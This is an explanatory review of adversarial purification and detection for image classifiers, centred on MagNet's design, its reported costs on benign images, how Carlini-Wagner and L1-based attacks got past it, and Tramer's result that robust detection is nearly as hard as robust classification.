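# Adversarial Purification With and Without a Detector

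## What purifiers and detectors do, and the errors each can make

Adversarial purification is a defence for machine-learning classifiers, usually image classifiers. A purifier alters each image before it reaches the classifier, to remove any changes an attacker has made. Some systems also use a detector, which decides whether an image has been attacked. A detector may be useful because purifiers damage some clean images and cannot repair some attacked ones. Whether it helps depends on its own errors and on how much the attacker knows about it.

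### Adversarial examples and their size

An adversarial example is an input deliberately altered to make a model misclassify it. In its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, the US standards institute NIST (2025) calls this an evasion attack, in which the attacker alters the input to a trained model without interfering with its training. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues, 2019) reproduces a well-known case in which a network correctly labels a photograph as a panda. After the attacker adds a pattern too faint for a person to notice, the same network labels it a gibbon with high confidence.

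An altered input x′ is an adversarial example for x if d(x′, x) < ε and ŷ(x′) ≠ ŷ(x), where d is a measure of distance, ε is the attacker's budget and ŷ is the classifier's label. In the simplest method of finding x′, the attacker calculates how the classifier's loss (a number that grows as the prediction gets worse) would respond to a small change in each pixel value, then moves every value by ε in whichever direction raises the loss. Stronger attacks repeat this in many small steps and bring the image back within the budget after each one.

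Researchers commonly use two distances. The L-infinity norm is the largest change to any single pixel value. The L2 norm is the Euclidean distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. Image files usually store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, and researchers rescale these to the range [0,1]. The usual L-infinity budget of 8/255 lets the attacker change every value by up to 8 of the original 255 steps, about 3 per cent of the range. The usual L2 budget for small images is 0.5.

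These budgets permit quite different attacks. A picture in CIFAR-10, a standard test set of 32-by-32 colour images, has 3,072 values. Changing every value by 8/255 gives an L2 distance of about 1.74, more than three times the L2 budget of 0.5. An attacker with that L2 budget can instead change a single value by half its range. *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (Lin, Guo and colleagues, 2026) treats 8/255 as imperceptible and also uses a larger budget of 64/255, at which a person can see the perturbation but still recognise the object.

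The main alternative to purification is adversarial training, which trains the classifier itself on attacked images. According to *Adversarial Training on Purification (AToP)* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2024), adversarial training resists known attacks better than purification does, but it handles unfamiliar attacks less well and requires retraining the classifier. The paper also reports that both methods lose some accuracy on clean images.

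### How a purifier changes an image

Most purifiers are based on the idea that attacks work by pushing an image away from the kind of images the classifier was trained on. Wiyatno and colleagues list this alongside rival explanations, including the near-linear behaviour of neural networks, and regard the question as open, but a purifier can use the idea without settling the question. A generative model trained on natural images estimates which images are likely, and the purifier uses that estimate to move the input towards likelier ones. *How Do Diffusion Models Improve* (2025) points out that the purifier's success should depend on how well the model has learned the distribution of natural images.

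The purifier can change the image in small steps, each of which makes the pixels slightly more typical. It can also add enough random noise to drown out the attacker's perturbation, then remove both together. *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification*, which introduced a purifier called DiffPure, gives a theoretical reason to choose the amount of noise carefully: too little leaves the perturbation in place, and too much destroys the features that determine the correct label. Cruder purifiers blur the image or compress it as a JPEG, without using a generative model.

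Purifiers rarely recover the image the attacker started from. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) analyzes several purifiers and reports that they mostly smooth or redirect perturbations and seldom restore the original response. Purifiers also alter clean images. In the same analysis, blurring and compression changed clean images little, whereas diffusion purifiers, which add noise and then remove it, made stronger, structured changes. The label usually stays the same, but sometimes the purifier removes a detail the classifier relied on.

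### How a detector scores an image

A detector reduces an input to a single number and compares it with a threshold. One way to get the number is to train a second classifier on benign and attacked examples. Another is to derive it from the purifier, on the assumption that a clean input should need little purification. For voice recordings, *Positive-Incentive Noise Predictor for Adversarial Purification in Speaker Verification* (2026) compares the verification system's score before and after purification and flags the recording if the score changes a lot. In *FlowPure*, Collaert, Rodríguez and colleagues (2025) instead measure how strongly their purifier initially pushes the input, before the input has changed.

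The speaker-verification work sets its thresholds on clean recordings alone. The operator chooses a false alarm rate, which is the share of clean recordings that the system may flag. For a rate of 5%, the threshold is the score that 5% of the clean recordings exceed. The miss rate is the share of attacked inputs that score below the threshold. It depends on the attacks, so it cannot be measured from clean data. Raising the threshold lowers the false alarm rate and raises the miss rate. The false alarm rate stays at the chosen level only while later benign inputs resemble the recordings used to set the threshold.

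### Three designs

A purify-all system has no detector and purifies every input. A reject-then-purify system rejects the inputs its detector flags and purifies the rest. MagNet, which Dongyu Meng and Hao Chen published in 2017, was the first well-known system to combine a detector with a purifier. A purify-if-flagged system purifies the flagged inputs and changes the rest little or not at all.

Suppose there are three versions of a cat photograph: the original, one with a perturbation of 8/255, and one with a perturbation too large for the purifier to undo. Suppose also that the detector passes the first and flags the third.

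| Design | Benign photograph | Slight perturbation | Gross perturbation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purify-all | The purifier alters it; the label usually survives | The purifier usually restores the right label | The purifier fails and the label stays wrong |
| Reject-then-purify | It passes the detector, and the purifier alters it anyway | If it passes the detector, the purifier usually restores the label; otherwise the system refuses it | The system refuses it |
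| Purify-if-flagged | It goes to the classifier with little or no change | If the detector flags it, the purifier usually restores the label; otherwise the attack reaches the classifier | The detector flags it, but the purifier fails and the label stays wrong |

In reject-then-purify, the detector rejects the gross attack, but the benign photograph still goes through the purifier, as it would in purify-all. In purify-if-flagged, the detector lets the benign photograph skip the purifier, but the gross attack is still mislabeled because the system cannot reject inputs. A designer who wanted both protections could use two thresholds, rejecting inputs that score above the higher one and purifying only those that score between the two.

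In *FaceGuard*, a defence for face recognition, Deb, Liu and Jain (2020) describe a trade-off between detection and purification. Small perturbations are hard to detect but do little harm to recognition after purification, while large ones are easy to detect but hard to purify. This is the best argument for combining a detector with a purifier, since each is strong where the other is weak. It particularly favours reject-then-purify, which still purifies a small perturbation that the detector misses, whereas purify-if-flagged lets it through unpurified.

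However, large perturbations are not always easy to detect. Lin and colleagues, in their study of AI agents that read web pages, examined a purifier that estimates how much noise to add to each input. When the perturbation was visible but varied smoothly across the picture, the estimate was hardly higher than for clean pages. The purifier does not accept or refuse inputs, so it is not quite a detector, but a detector built on the same estimate would have missed those attacks. Detection depends on how unusual the perturbation is by the score in use, and size is only a rough guide to that.

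### Four errors

The purifier can make two errors. The first is false purification, where it purifies a benign input, which does harm when it turns a correct prediction into a wrong one. Deb and colleagues warn that in face recognition, a purifier without a detector may "purify" genuine faces and so cause the system to reject the people they belong to. *MalPurifier* (2023), on the detection of malicious Android apps, describes how a purifier can mistake clean data for an attack and "restore" it into something with the features of malware. The second error is failed repair, where the classifier still gets an attacked input wrong after purification.

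A detector can raise a false alarm by flagging a benign input, or miss an attack by passing an attacked one. The severity of each error depends on the design. In reject-then-purify, a false alarm refuses a legitimate user, while in purify-if-flagged it causes an unnecessary purification, after which most images are still classified correctly. A missed attack is more serious in purify-if-flagged, where the input reaches the classifier unpurified, than in reject-then-purify, where it is still purified. Adding a detector therefore exchanges some errors for others, and whether this is worthwhile depends on how often attacks arrive and how much harm each kind of error does.

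The phrase "brute force" can refer to two different attacks. One is the gross perturbation in the table, which overwhelms the purifier by its size. The other is exhaustive guessing, as in password security. Calling the first a "brute-force attack" and the second "repeated submission" or "search" is clearer. Many purifiers add fresh random noise on every run, so an attacker can keep sending the same attacked image, which may fail on one attempt and succeed on the next. If an image gets past the defence one time in ten, ten independent attempts give the attacker about a 65 per cent chance of at least one success. A purifier with no randomness gives the same output every time, so repeated submission gains nothing against it, but a gross perturbation may still defeat it. Collaert and colleagues allow for repeated submission by sending each attacked image ten times and reporting both the average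 accuracy and a worst-case accuracy that counts a single failure in ten as a successful attack.

### Measuring a defence

Clean accuracy, which many papers call standard accuracy, is the share of unattacked inputs that the defended system labels correctly. A fall in clean accuracy can understate false purification because it is a net figure. For example, if a classifier labels 950 of 1,000 benign photographs correctly, and a purifier causes it to mislabel 60 of those but correctly label 10 of the others, the total falls to 900. Clean accuracy drops by 5 points, although 6 per cent of the photographs lost a correct label. Evaluating a system that refuses inputs also requires a false alarm rate, since a refused photograph gets no label.

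Robust accuracy is accuracy on inputs that a stated attack has altered. It means little without a description of the attack, including what the attacker knew. NIST distinguishes white-box attackers, who know everything about the system, from black-box attackers, who know almost nothing and can at most send queries, with grey-box attackers in between. For purifiers, the important question is whether the attacker knows about the defence. A preprocessor-blind attacker has full access to the classifier but no knowledge of the purifier or detector. Yoon, Hwang and Lee (2021), in *Adversarial Purification with Score-based Generative Models*, rank this as the weakest attack in their tests. They class it as black-box but note that others call it grey-box, so these labels alone are not very informative. An adaptive attacker designs the attack with knowledge of the whole defence, which NIST classes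 as a white-box attack.

Tests against preprocessor-blind and adaptive attackers measure different things. A preprocessor-blind attacker optimises the perturbation against the bare classifier, and almost any change to the input before classification may spoil it. High robust accuracy then means that the perturbation did not survive a change it was not designed for. An adaptive attacker looks for a perturbation that does survive. In the web-page study, Lin and colleagues found that ordinary JPEG compression lost most of its apparent robustness once the attacker optimised the perturbation through the compression step. Robust accuracy of 80 per cent against blind attacks is therefore no evidence that a defence is better than one with 60 per cent against adaptive attacks.

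Even an adaptive attack can overstate a purifier's robustness if the attack is weak. To attack through a purifier, the attacker needs to know how changes to the input affect the final label, which is hard to calculate through a long chain of random steps. A common shortcut, BPDA (backward pass differentiable approximation), runs the real purifier forwards but in its basic form calculates the attack's next step as if the purifier had left the image unchanged. That assumption is nearly true for blurring or compression, but *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* finds it far from true for diffusion purifiers, against which BPDA is much less effective. A diffusion purifier may therefore score well against BPDA because the approximation is poor. Robust accuracy under an adaptive attack is only an upper bound, and Collaert and colleagues cite several studies in which better attacks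 lowered it for diffusion purifiers.

There is some disagreement about which attacker to plan for. Collaert and colleagues give most weight to the preprocessor-blind attacker because many deployed systems now use openly available models, which an attacker can study without learning what preprocessing is applied before them. NIST argues for white-box testing because it shows how a system performs against the worst adversary. Collaert and colleagues' argument holds only while the defence stays secret. Once it leaks, an attacker who faces both a purifier and a detector must find a single perturbation that keeps the detector's score below the threshold and still produces the wrong label after any purification.

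## How MagNet rejects large perturbations and repairs small ones

MagNet makes an attacker meet both of those conditions at once. It places one or more detectors in front of a purifier, which *MagNet* (Meng and Chen, 2017) calls a reformer. The system is now mainly of historical interest, because Carlini and Wagner (2017) soon bypassed it with more than 99% success in *MagNet and "Efficient Defenses Against Adversarial Attacks" are Not Robust*. But Meng and Chen measured how detection and repair each perform as perturbations grow, and they gave enough detail to estimate how much each component degrades performance on benign images.

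### The autoencoder

Meng and Chen assume that natural images lie on a thin surface, or manifold, within the space of all possible images. On this view, a classifier can mislabel an attacked image for two reasons. The image may be far from the manifold, where the classifier has learned nothing useful but must still choose a label, or it may be close to the manifold but in a region where the classifier generalises badly. MagNet tries to reject the distant images and move the nearby ones back towards the manifold.

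MagNet rejects large perturbations and repairs small ones using autoencoders, which are neural networks that learn to copy their input. An encoder turns the image x into an internal representation, and a decoder turns that representation back into an image, ae(x). Training minimises the average squared difference between x and ae(x) over a set of natural images. The designer has to make copying harder to stop the network from passing every pixel through unchanged. For MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, one of MagNet's autoencoders halves the image's height and width before restoring them. The CIFAR-10 autoencoder keeps the full size, but Meng and Chen added random noise to its training images so that it would learn to remove noise as it copied.

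Meng and Chen trained MagNet's autoencoders on natural images alone. Earlier detectors had learned from examples of particular attacks, and Meng and Chen describe one that generalised badly. It raised many false alarms when trained on slight perturbations, and missed slight perturbations when trained on large ones.

### Two kinds of detector

The simpler detector uses the reconstruction error, E(x) = ‖x − ae(x)‖ₚ. An autoencoder should copy an image well if it resembles the training images and badly otherwise, so a large error suggests that the image lies far from the manifold. A larger p gives more weight to a few big pixel changes and less to many small ones. Meng and Chen used two detectors on MNIST, one with the L1 norm (the sum of the absolute changes) and one with L2, and a single L1 detector on CIFAR-10.

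A slight perturbation may hardly affect the reconstruction error, so on CIFAR-10 MagNet also compares the classifier's predictions before and after reconstruction. For a benign image, x and ae(x) are nearly the same and the predictions should be too. For an attacked image, the predictions can differ greatly even when the pixels do not. Let P be the classifier's probabilities for x, Q its probabilities for ae(x), and M = ½(P + Q) their average. The Jensen-Shannon divergence is

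JSD(P ‖ Q) = ½ KL(P ‖ M) + ½ KL(Q ‖ M), where KL(P ‖ M) = Σᵢ P(i) log(P(i) / M(i))

and the sum runs over the classes. It is zero when the two predictions are identical and reaches its maximum, log 2, when they share no class at all.

Classifiers are often so confident that this divergence stays close to zero. A classifier first computes a raw score for each class, called a logit, then converts the logits into probabilities with the softmax function, exp(lᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(lⱼ). Suppose there are two classes, and reconstruction cuts the leading class's logit from 20 to 10 while the other stays at 0. The leading class gets a probability above 99.99% both times, and the divergence is only about 0.00002. Meng and Chen therefore divide every logit by a temperature T before applying softmax. With T = 10, the two probabilities become 88% and 73%, and the divergence rises to about 0.018, roughly a thousand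 times larger. They used two of these detectors together, with temperatures of 10 and 40, because lower temperatures were better at catching attacks that had only just changed the label, and higher ones were better at catching attacks that had made the classifier confident in the wrong label.

### Thresholds and the reformer

Meng and Chen set each detector's threshold from a permitted false alarm rate on 5,000 benign validation images. On MNIST, they allowed each detector to flag 0.1% of these images, or five. On CIFAR-10, they allowed 0.5% for the reconstruction-error detector and 1% for each divergence detector. MagNet rejects an input if any detector flags it, so false alarms accumulate as detectors are added.

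If no detector flags the image x, MagNet gives the classifier the autoencoder's reconstruction, ae(x), instead. The classifier needs no retraining. Meng and Chen considered a reformer that only adds random noise, but noise alters benign and attacked images alike, and they wanted one that would leave benign images almost unchanged. Their autoencoder only partly achieves this. In their printed examples, the attacker's perturbation has no obvious pattern, but the difference that remains after repair follows the shapes in the original picture. Most of that difference is therefore probably the autoencoder's own reconstruction error, which also affects benign images.

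### The cost on benign images

MagNet lowered accuracy on benign images from 99.4% to 99.1% on MNIST and from 90.6% to 86.8% on CIFAR-10. Meng and Chen call the first loss negligible and the second small, but the share of benign CIFAR-10 images without a correct label rose from 9.4% to 13.2%, an increase of about two-fifths.

Refusing a benign image counts as an error here, so the loss of 3.8 points on CIFAR-10 combines the detectors' false alarms with the reformer's damage. The paper does not separate the two, but the detectors' thresholds give a rough bound. If the three detectors flagged test images at the rates allowed on the validation set and never flagged the same image twice, they would refuse 0.5 + 1 + 1 = 2.5% of them. They would then account for at most 2.5 points of the loss, and the reformer for at least 1.3. The detectors' real share is probably smaller, because the two divergence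 detectors differ only in temperature and are likely to flag many of the same images, and because refusing an image that the classifier would have mislabelled does not lower accuracy.

Another experiment in the paper gives a more direct estimate of how much the reformer lowers accuracy on benign images. To make MagNet less predictable, Meng and Chen trained eight reformers from which the system could pick at random. Without detectors, these had accuracies of 88.7% to 89.3% on benign CIFAR-10 images, a loss of 1.3 to 1.9 points. If the main reformer lowered accuracy by the same amount, the detectors would have to account for the other 1.9 to 2.5 points, close to the most they could. But the eight reformers had eight filters in each hidden layer instead of three, and a much shorter training run that also trained them to differ from one another. They therefore give only a rough estimate for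 the main reformer, which may well have lowered accuracy more.

In *On the Limitation of MagNet Defense against L1-based Adversarial Examples*, Lu, Chen and colleagues (2018) trained their own copies of MagNet and found similar losses in accuracy on benign images, from 99.42% to 99.13% on MNIST and from 86.91% to 83.33% on CIFAR-10. They also tried adding the two divergence detectors to the MNIST system, which Meng and Chen had not thought necessary, and accuracy on benign digits fell to 97.75%. Since the reformer's design was unchanged, nearly all of the extra 1.38-point loss must come from false alarms. Widening the CIFAR-10 autoencoder from three filters to 256 recovered less than a tenth of a point.

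On clean accuracy alone, a purify-all system with the same reformer would do better, because it would refuse no benign images.

### Detection, repair and the dip between them

MagNet can only help on attacked images. Meng and Chen call their main test a black-box attack, but their attacks were preprocessor-blind, meaning they used full knowledge of the classifier and ignored MagNet. On MNIST, accuracy with MagNet was above 99% against nine of ten attacks. Some of these attacks were weak, and the weakest left the undefended classifier 96.8% accurate. CIFAR-10 was a harder test. The table gives some of the results, with perturbation sizes on the [0,1] scale, where 0.025 is about 6/255.

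| Attack on CIFAR-10 | Perturbation size | No defence | With MagNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| One step, L-infinity | 0.025 | 46.0% | 99.9% |
| One step, L-infinity | 0.050 | 40.5% | 100.0% |
| Many steps, L-infinity | 0.010 | 28.6% | 96.0% |
| Many steps, L-infinity | 0.025 | 11.1% | 99.9% |
| Many steps, L2 | 0.25 | 18.4% | 76.3% |
| Many steps, L2 | 0.50 | 6.6% | 83.3% |

In each pair, the larger perturbation does more harm to the undefended classifier but less to MagNet, whose detectors catch more of the larger perturbations.

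Meng and Chen examined this more closely with Carlini and Wagner's attack, which searches for the smallest perturbation that changes the label. The attacker can also set a confidence, κ, which is the margin by which a wrong class's logit must exceed the right one's. At κ = 0 the attacked image lies just across the boundary between two labels, and raising κ makes the classifier more confident in the wrong label but requires a larger perturbation. In *A Two-Pronged Defense against Adversarial Examples*, the slides for their talk, Meng and Chen (2017) explain that the attacker must choose between a small distortion, which is harder to notice, and a large one, which transfers better to other models.

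On CIFAR-10, Meng and Chen raised the attack's confidence, κ, from 0 to 100, and the undefended classifier failed on nearly every image throughout. At low κ, the image was still close to the manifold, and the reformer's reconstruction usually restored the label. The reformer repaired fewer images as κ rose. The detectors missed most of the small perturbations but caught the large ones, which the autoencoder could not reconstruct well. With the reformer and detectors together, MagNet's score stayed above 80% at every κ, but it dipped in the middle, where perturbations were too large for the reformer and too small for the detectors. Meng and Chen call this dip a "window of opportunity" for the attacker.

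An attacker who can choose κ will pick the value at the bottom of the dip, so the lowest score matters more than the average. Lu and colleagues could not reproduce the published defence results with the copies of MagNet they trained. Their MNIST scores dipped to about 90% at confidence levels between 10 and 20, whereas Meng and Chen had seen no dip on MNIST. On CIFAR-10, 52% of the attacked images got past the whole system at a confidence of 20, so MagNet scored 48%, compared with more than 80% in the original paper. An attack that also limited the L1 distance succeeded even more often, and none of these attackers knew about MagNet.

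Adding the two divergence detectors on MNIST raised the score to above 96% at every confidence level of the Carlini-Wagner attack, but it also lowered accuracy on benign digits by 1.38 percentage points. More sensitive detection can therefore remove much of the dip, but it also rejects more benign inputs.

MagNet's detector does poorly in more recent tests. Kaul, Babar and colleagues (2026) compared it with their own detector in *Provable Adversarial Detection*, measuring how accurately it sorted CIFAR-10 images into clean and attacked. It was right 81.0% of the time for a standard many-step attack, 74.1% for AutoAttack, a widely used suite of strong attacks, 56.7% for the Carlini-Wagner attack, and 44.7% for the one-step attack. Guessing would give 50% if clean and attacked images were equally common. These figures suggest that MagNet's detector adds little against several common attacks,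 but they are not directly comparable with Meng and Chen's because they leave out the reformer, which might have repaired many of the images that the detector missed.

### When a refusal counts as a success

Meng and Chen count an attacked image as a success if the classifier labels it correctly or a detector rejects it. A clean image counts only if it is labeled correctly. This explains why MagNet scored 100% on CIFAR-10 images with a one-step perturbation of 0.05 but 86.8% on clean images. Even without MagNet, the classifier labels only 90.6% of clean images correctly, so the 100% almost certainly includes many rejections. The paper's results for the ten attacks do not include the number of rejections.

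Rejecting an attacked input may be enough for a login system, since it keeps an impostor out, but it is much less useful to someone who needs an answer. Morimoto, Morita and Ono (2026), in *Rectifying Adversarial Examples Using Their Vulnerabilities*, give the example of an autonomous car and an attacked stop sign. If the car discards the image, it will not stop. Programming it to stop whenever it detects an attack is also dangerous, because the attacked sign might have been a speed limit. An attacker who only wants to disrupt the service can do so by getting inputs rejected, which is easy with a large perturbation.

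Morimoto and colleagues propose to recover the correct label by attacking the flagged image again until the classifier assigns it a different label. If the first attack pushed the image just across a decision boundary, the second will probably push it back. They expect more difficulty with images further from the boundary, so high-confidence attacks, which MagNet's reformer cannot repair, are likely to be hard for this method too.

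Chen, Raghuram and colleagues (2023) argue in *Stratified Adversarial Robustness with Rejection* that evaluators should penalize refusals less as the perturbation grows. Refusing a slightly perturbed image is a serious mistake because a good classifier could have labelled it correctly, but refusal may be the best available outcome for a heavily perturbed image. One of their formulas sets the penalty for refusing an image with a perturbation of size r, under a budget of ε, at (1 − r/ε)ᵗ, compared with 1 for a wrong label. With t = 1, the penalty is 0.75 at a quarter of the budget and zero at the full budget.

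Not penalising refusals can hide a defence's weakness. One earlier defence refused only 1.82% of clean MNIST digits, and its robust accuracy was 75.50% at a perturbation budget of 0.4 when refusals of attacked digits weren't penalised. But for 99.30% of the digits, it refused some perturbation no larger than 0.02, a twentieth of the budget, so an attacker could have made it refuse almost any digit with a very slight change. MagNet is in principle better suited to a penalty that is larger for refusing smaller perturbations, because it tries to repair slight perturbations and keeps most of its refusals for large ones.

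### DSVDD-AE, a recent system with the same arrangement

Matsumura, Tarutani and Miyaji (2026), in *Adversarial Defense Using Latent Anomaly Detection and Image Purification*, also combine a detector with an autoencoder that purifies images. They reason that an attacker who knows about a reconstruction-error detector can keep the reconstruction error small, so their system, DSVDD-AE, relies mainly on the autoencoder's internal representation. DSVDD stands for deep support vector data description, which trains a network to place normal data near a centre and treats distance from that centre as a sign of an anomaly.

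The encoder compresses the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image into a vector z of 128 numbers. During training, the system pulls each image's vector towards one of ten fixed centres, one for each class, while the decoder learns to reproduce the image as x̂. The detector's score is

s(x) = minₖ ‖z − cₖ‖² + 0.1 ‖x − x̂‖²

where cₖ is the centre for class k. The first term is the squared distance to the nearest centre, and the second is a reconstruction error like MagNet's with a small weight. Matsumura and colleagues take a percentile of the training images' scores as the threshold. They preferred the 90th percentile, which gave the best sum of the detection rate and the share of benign images passed, and also tested the 99th to reduce false alarms. Unlike Meng and Chen, they used attacked images to make this choice. They also trained the classifier on reconstructed images, so that it could adapt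 to the purifier's distortions. The better of their two versions adds randomness to z, and the results below are for that one.

Matsumura and colleagues' main measure, the defence success rate, is the share of attacked images that the detector flags or the classifier labels correctly. Meng and Chen used the same rule, but Matsumura and colleagues report the two parts separately. They also give results for AdMVAE, an earlier purifier that has no detector. The attacks took 20 steps with an L-infinity budget of 8/255. The blind attacker knew only the classifier. The informed attacker also knew the defence and optimised the perturbation through the purifier, but did not try to avoid detection.

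| System | Attacker | Passed and correctly labelled | Flagged | Defence success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DSVDD-AE, 90th percentile | Blind | 68.26% | 11.08% | 79.34% |
| DSVDD-AE, 99th percentile | Blind | 72.83% | 1.14% | 73.97% |
| AdMVAE | Blind | 76.25% | No detector | 76.25% |
| DSVDD-AE, 90th percentile | Informed | 0.18% | 30.10% | 30.28% |
| DSVDD-AE, 99th percentile | Informed | 0.20% | 19.93% | 20.13% |
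| AdMVAE | Informed | 37.66% | No detector | 37.66% |

The detector contributed almost nothing against the blind attacker because it hardly distinguished attacked images from benign ones. At the 90th percentile, it flagged 11.08% of attacked images and 9.19% of benign ones. Moving the threshold from the 99th to the 90th percentile still improved the defence success rate, because every flagged attack counts as a success. The change added about 9.9 percentage points of flagged images and removed about 4.6 points of correctly labelled ones, so nearly half of the newly flagged images would otherwise have been labelled correctly.

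Under the informed attack, fewer than one in 500 attacked images was classified correctly after purification. Here the detector did distinguish attacked images from benign ones. At the 99th percentile threshold, it flagged 19.93% of the attacked images and only 0.97% of the benign ones. As with MagNet, detection worked best where repair had failed, but it still missed about four in five attacks at that threshold.

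Matsumura and colleagues then had the attacker also try to keep the detector's score low. The defence success rate rose to 54.37%, and they conclude that avoiding detection leaves the attacker less freedom to cause a wrong label. That is the main theoretical argument for using a detector with a purifier, and the result is consistent with it. But an attacker can ignore the detector, and when the researchers varied the weight the attack gave to evasion, it worked best with none. The system's robustness against the attacks tested is therefore at most 30.28%. An attack that balanced the two aims better might lower it further.

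DSVDD-AE also lowers accuracy on benign images, from 94.40% for an undefended classifier to 79.47% for the defended system. The compression to 128 numbers probably explains most of the loss, since MagNet's CIFAR-10 autoencoder kept the image at full size and MagNet as a whole lost only 3.8 points. The 79.47% may be an overestimate. It is the same at both thresholds, although the false alarm rate is more than nine times higher at one than at the other, which suggests that refused images were not counted as errors. If so, the system could be labelling as few as 70% of benign images correctly at the 90th percentile. AdMVAE labelled 86.33% of benign images correctly, and it labelled more attacked images correctly than DSVDD-AE against both attackers. It too relies on randomness that makes an attacker's calculations harder, so a stronger attack might reduce its lead.

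## How MagNet was defeated, and why robust detection is hard

Within about a year of MagNet's publication, two attacks got past both its detectors and its reformer, and only one of them required knowledge of MagNet. Tramèr later proved a limit on how much any detector can help against an attacker who knows about it.

### An attacker who knew about MagNet

Meng and Chen claimed that MagNet would resist an attacker who knew the classifier in full and knew that MagNet was protecting it, but did not know the parameters of MagNet's autoencoders. They never claimed that it could withstand an attacker who knew everything about it.

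Carlini and Wagner tested this claim by training their own autoencoders and attacking those instead. Adversarial examples often transfer, meaning that an image made to fool one model also fools another built for the same task. Theirs made MagNet produce a chosen wrong label 99% of the time on MNIST and 100% of the time on CIFAR-10. MagNet did force the attacker to use larger perturbations. The average L2 distance from the original image rose from 1.64 to 2.25 on MNIST (37%) and from 0.30 to 0.45 on CIFAR-10 (50%), but 0.45 is still within the usual L2 budget of 0.5.

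The attacker had to get past MagNet's detectors and its reformer with a single perturbation, but these two goals hardly conflict. The reconstruction-error detector and the reformer both use autoencoders trained on the same kind of images. If the autoencoders copy an attacked image faithfully, including the perturbation, the detector measures little reconstruction error and the reformer leaves the perturbation in place. The divergence detectors also fail, because the classifier makes the same wrong prediction before and after reconstruction.

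Carlini and Wagner also attacked APE-GAN, a purifier with no detector, and succeeded every time. APE-GAN increased the average perturbation needed to fool the classifier by 6% on MNIST and 67% on CIFAR-10, and the CIFAR-10 increase was proportionally larger than MagNet's. The comparison is rough, since the undefended classifiers differed and the attacker had full knowledge of APE-GAN, but it doesn't suggest that MagNet's detectors made the attack much harder. APE-GAN also increased the attacked images' distance from the originals by about a third.

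### An attacker who did not

Lu and colleagues showed that an attacker can defeat MagNet without knowing it is there, whereas Carlini and Wagner's attacker had to know. Their attack penalises the L1 distance as well as the L2 distance, which removes small changes to unimportant pixels and concentrates the perturbation where it has most effect. Like the attacks in Meng and Chen's tests, it was preprocessor-blind. At its best settings, it beat MagNet on 90% of MNIST digits and 80% of CIFAR-10 images, compared with 10% and 52% for the standard Carlini-Wagner attack.

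The CIFAR-10 images that evaded MagNet had an average L2 distance of 0.81 from the originals, about six times the 0.13 of the standard attack, though their L1 distance was somewhat smaller. So a perturbation can be larger by one common measure and still be more likely to escape detection. Meng and Chen had used only one kind of attack to measure the dip in accuracy between the perturbations MagNet could repair and those it could detect.

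Hsu, Lu and colleagues (2018), in *On the Utility of Conditional Generation Based Mutual Information*, report MagNet's results by attack confidence. On CIFAR-10, MagNet stopped about 70% of the L1-based attacks at a confidence of zero and about 90% at a confidence of 80, but only about 26% between 10 and 20. The reformer and the detectors therefore made up for each other's failures only when attack confidence was very low or very high.

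Lu and colleagues tried to close the gap on MNIST by adding the two divergence detectors, by widening the autoencoders from three filters to 256, and by doing both.

| MagNet on MNIST | Accuracy on benign digits | Best success rate of the L1-based attack |
|---|---|---|
| Original design | 99.13% | 90.2% |
| With divergence detectors | 97.75% | 55.6% |
| With wider autoencoders | 99.24% | 94.3% |
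| With both | 97.55% | 66.3% |

The extra detectors helped but caused more false alarms, as already described. The wider autoencoders copied benign digits slightly better but made the attack more successful, and on CIFAR-10 they raised its best success rate from 79.8% to 93.7%. One plausible explanation is that an autoencoder that copies images better also copies some perturbations better. This cannot be true of every perturbation, because the wider autoencoders improved the defence against the standard attack.

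Hsu and colleagues added a different detector, which estimates how much information the classifier's predictions before and after reconstruction have in common. It cut the L1-based attack's best success rate on MNIST from about 90% to 67% and lowered accuracy on benign digits by half a percentage point. On CIFAR-10 it improved the defense against that attack by at most three percentage points. The attacker still knew nothing about MagNet or the new detector.

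### Other detectors fail in the same way

MagNet's weakness was common among detectors at the time. Earlier in 2017, Carlini and Wagner (2017) had tested ten other detectors and evaded all of them in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*. Against an attacker who knew the detector, five added no robustness, three added a little, and two helped only on simple datasets.

One of the ten detectors added an extra class to a digit classifier and trained the network to assign attacked images to it. On MNIST, it flagged 98.5% of attacks by attackers who did not know about it. Attackers who did know succeeded every time, and the average L2 distance rose by only 10%, from 2.05 to 2.26. On CIFAR-10, even against unaware attackers, this kind of detector had to flag 40% of benign images to catch 70% of attacks.

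Carlini and Wagner conclude that the properties these detectors looked for are not intrinsic to adversarial examples. Existing attacks happened to produce them, but a motivated attacker could avoid them. Later reviews of other kinds of defence had similar results. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) describes a persistent cycle in which researchers propose defences and adaptive attacks break them, including all thirteen defences that one team examined in 2020.

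### From detecting attacks to classifying them

*Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (Tramèr, 2021) gives a more general reason to doubt that these failures just mean nobody has yet found the right detector. Tramèr considers any system that either labels an input or rejects it, which includes MagNet as a whole, with its reformer. Such a system is robust at distance ε for a clean input x if it labels x correctly and, for every input within ε of x, either gives the correct label or rejects it. An ordinary classifier cannot reject, so to be robust it must label all of those inputs correctly.

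Tramèr proved that anyone who has a rejecting system robust at distance ε can build an ordinary classifier robust at ε/2. The classifier works as follows on an input x̂:

1. Run the rejecting system on x̂. If it gives a label, return that label.
2. If it rejects x̂, search all the points within ε/2 of x̂ for one that it accepts, and return the label of that point.

Suppose the attacker has moved a clean input x by at most ε/2 to reach x̂. The search always finds a point, because x itself lies within ε/2 of x̂ and the system accepts x. Any point x′ that the search finds is within ε/2 of x̂, so by the triangle inequality it is within ε of x. The system accepts x′ and is robust at that distance, so it labels x′ correctly.

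Suppose, for example, that each input is a single number. The clean inputs are 2, with label A, and 8, with label B. The system labels everything up to 3 as A and everything from 7 upwards as B, and rejects the numbers in between. It is robust at ε = 4, since an attacker who starts from 2 can get no further than 6, which the system rejects. If an attacker moves the 2 to 4, a distance of ε/2, the system rejects the 4, so the new classifier searches from 2 to 6. The only accepted points there are those from 2 to 3, all labelled A, so it returns A. If the attacker moves the 2 to 5 instead, the search runs from 3 to 7 and finds both labels, so the guarantee holds only up to half the original distance.

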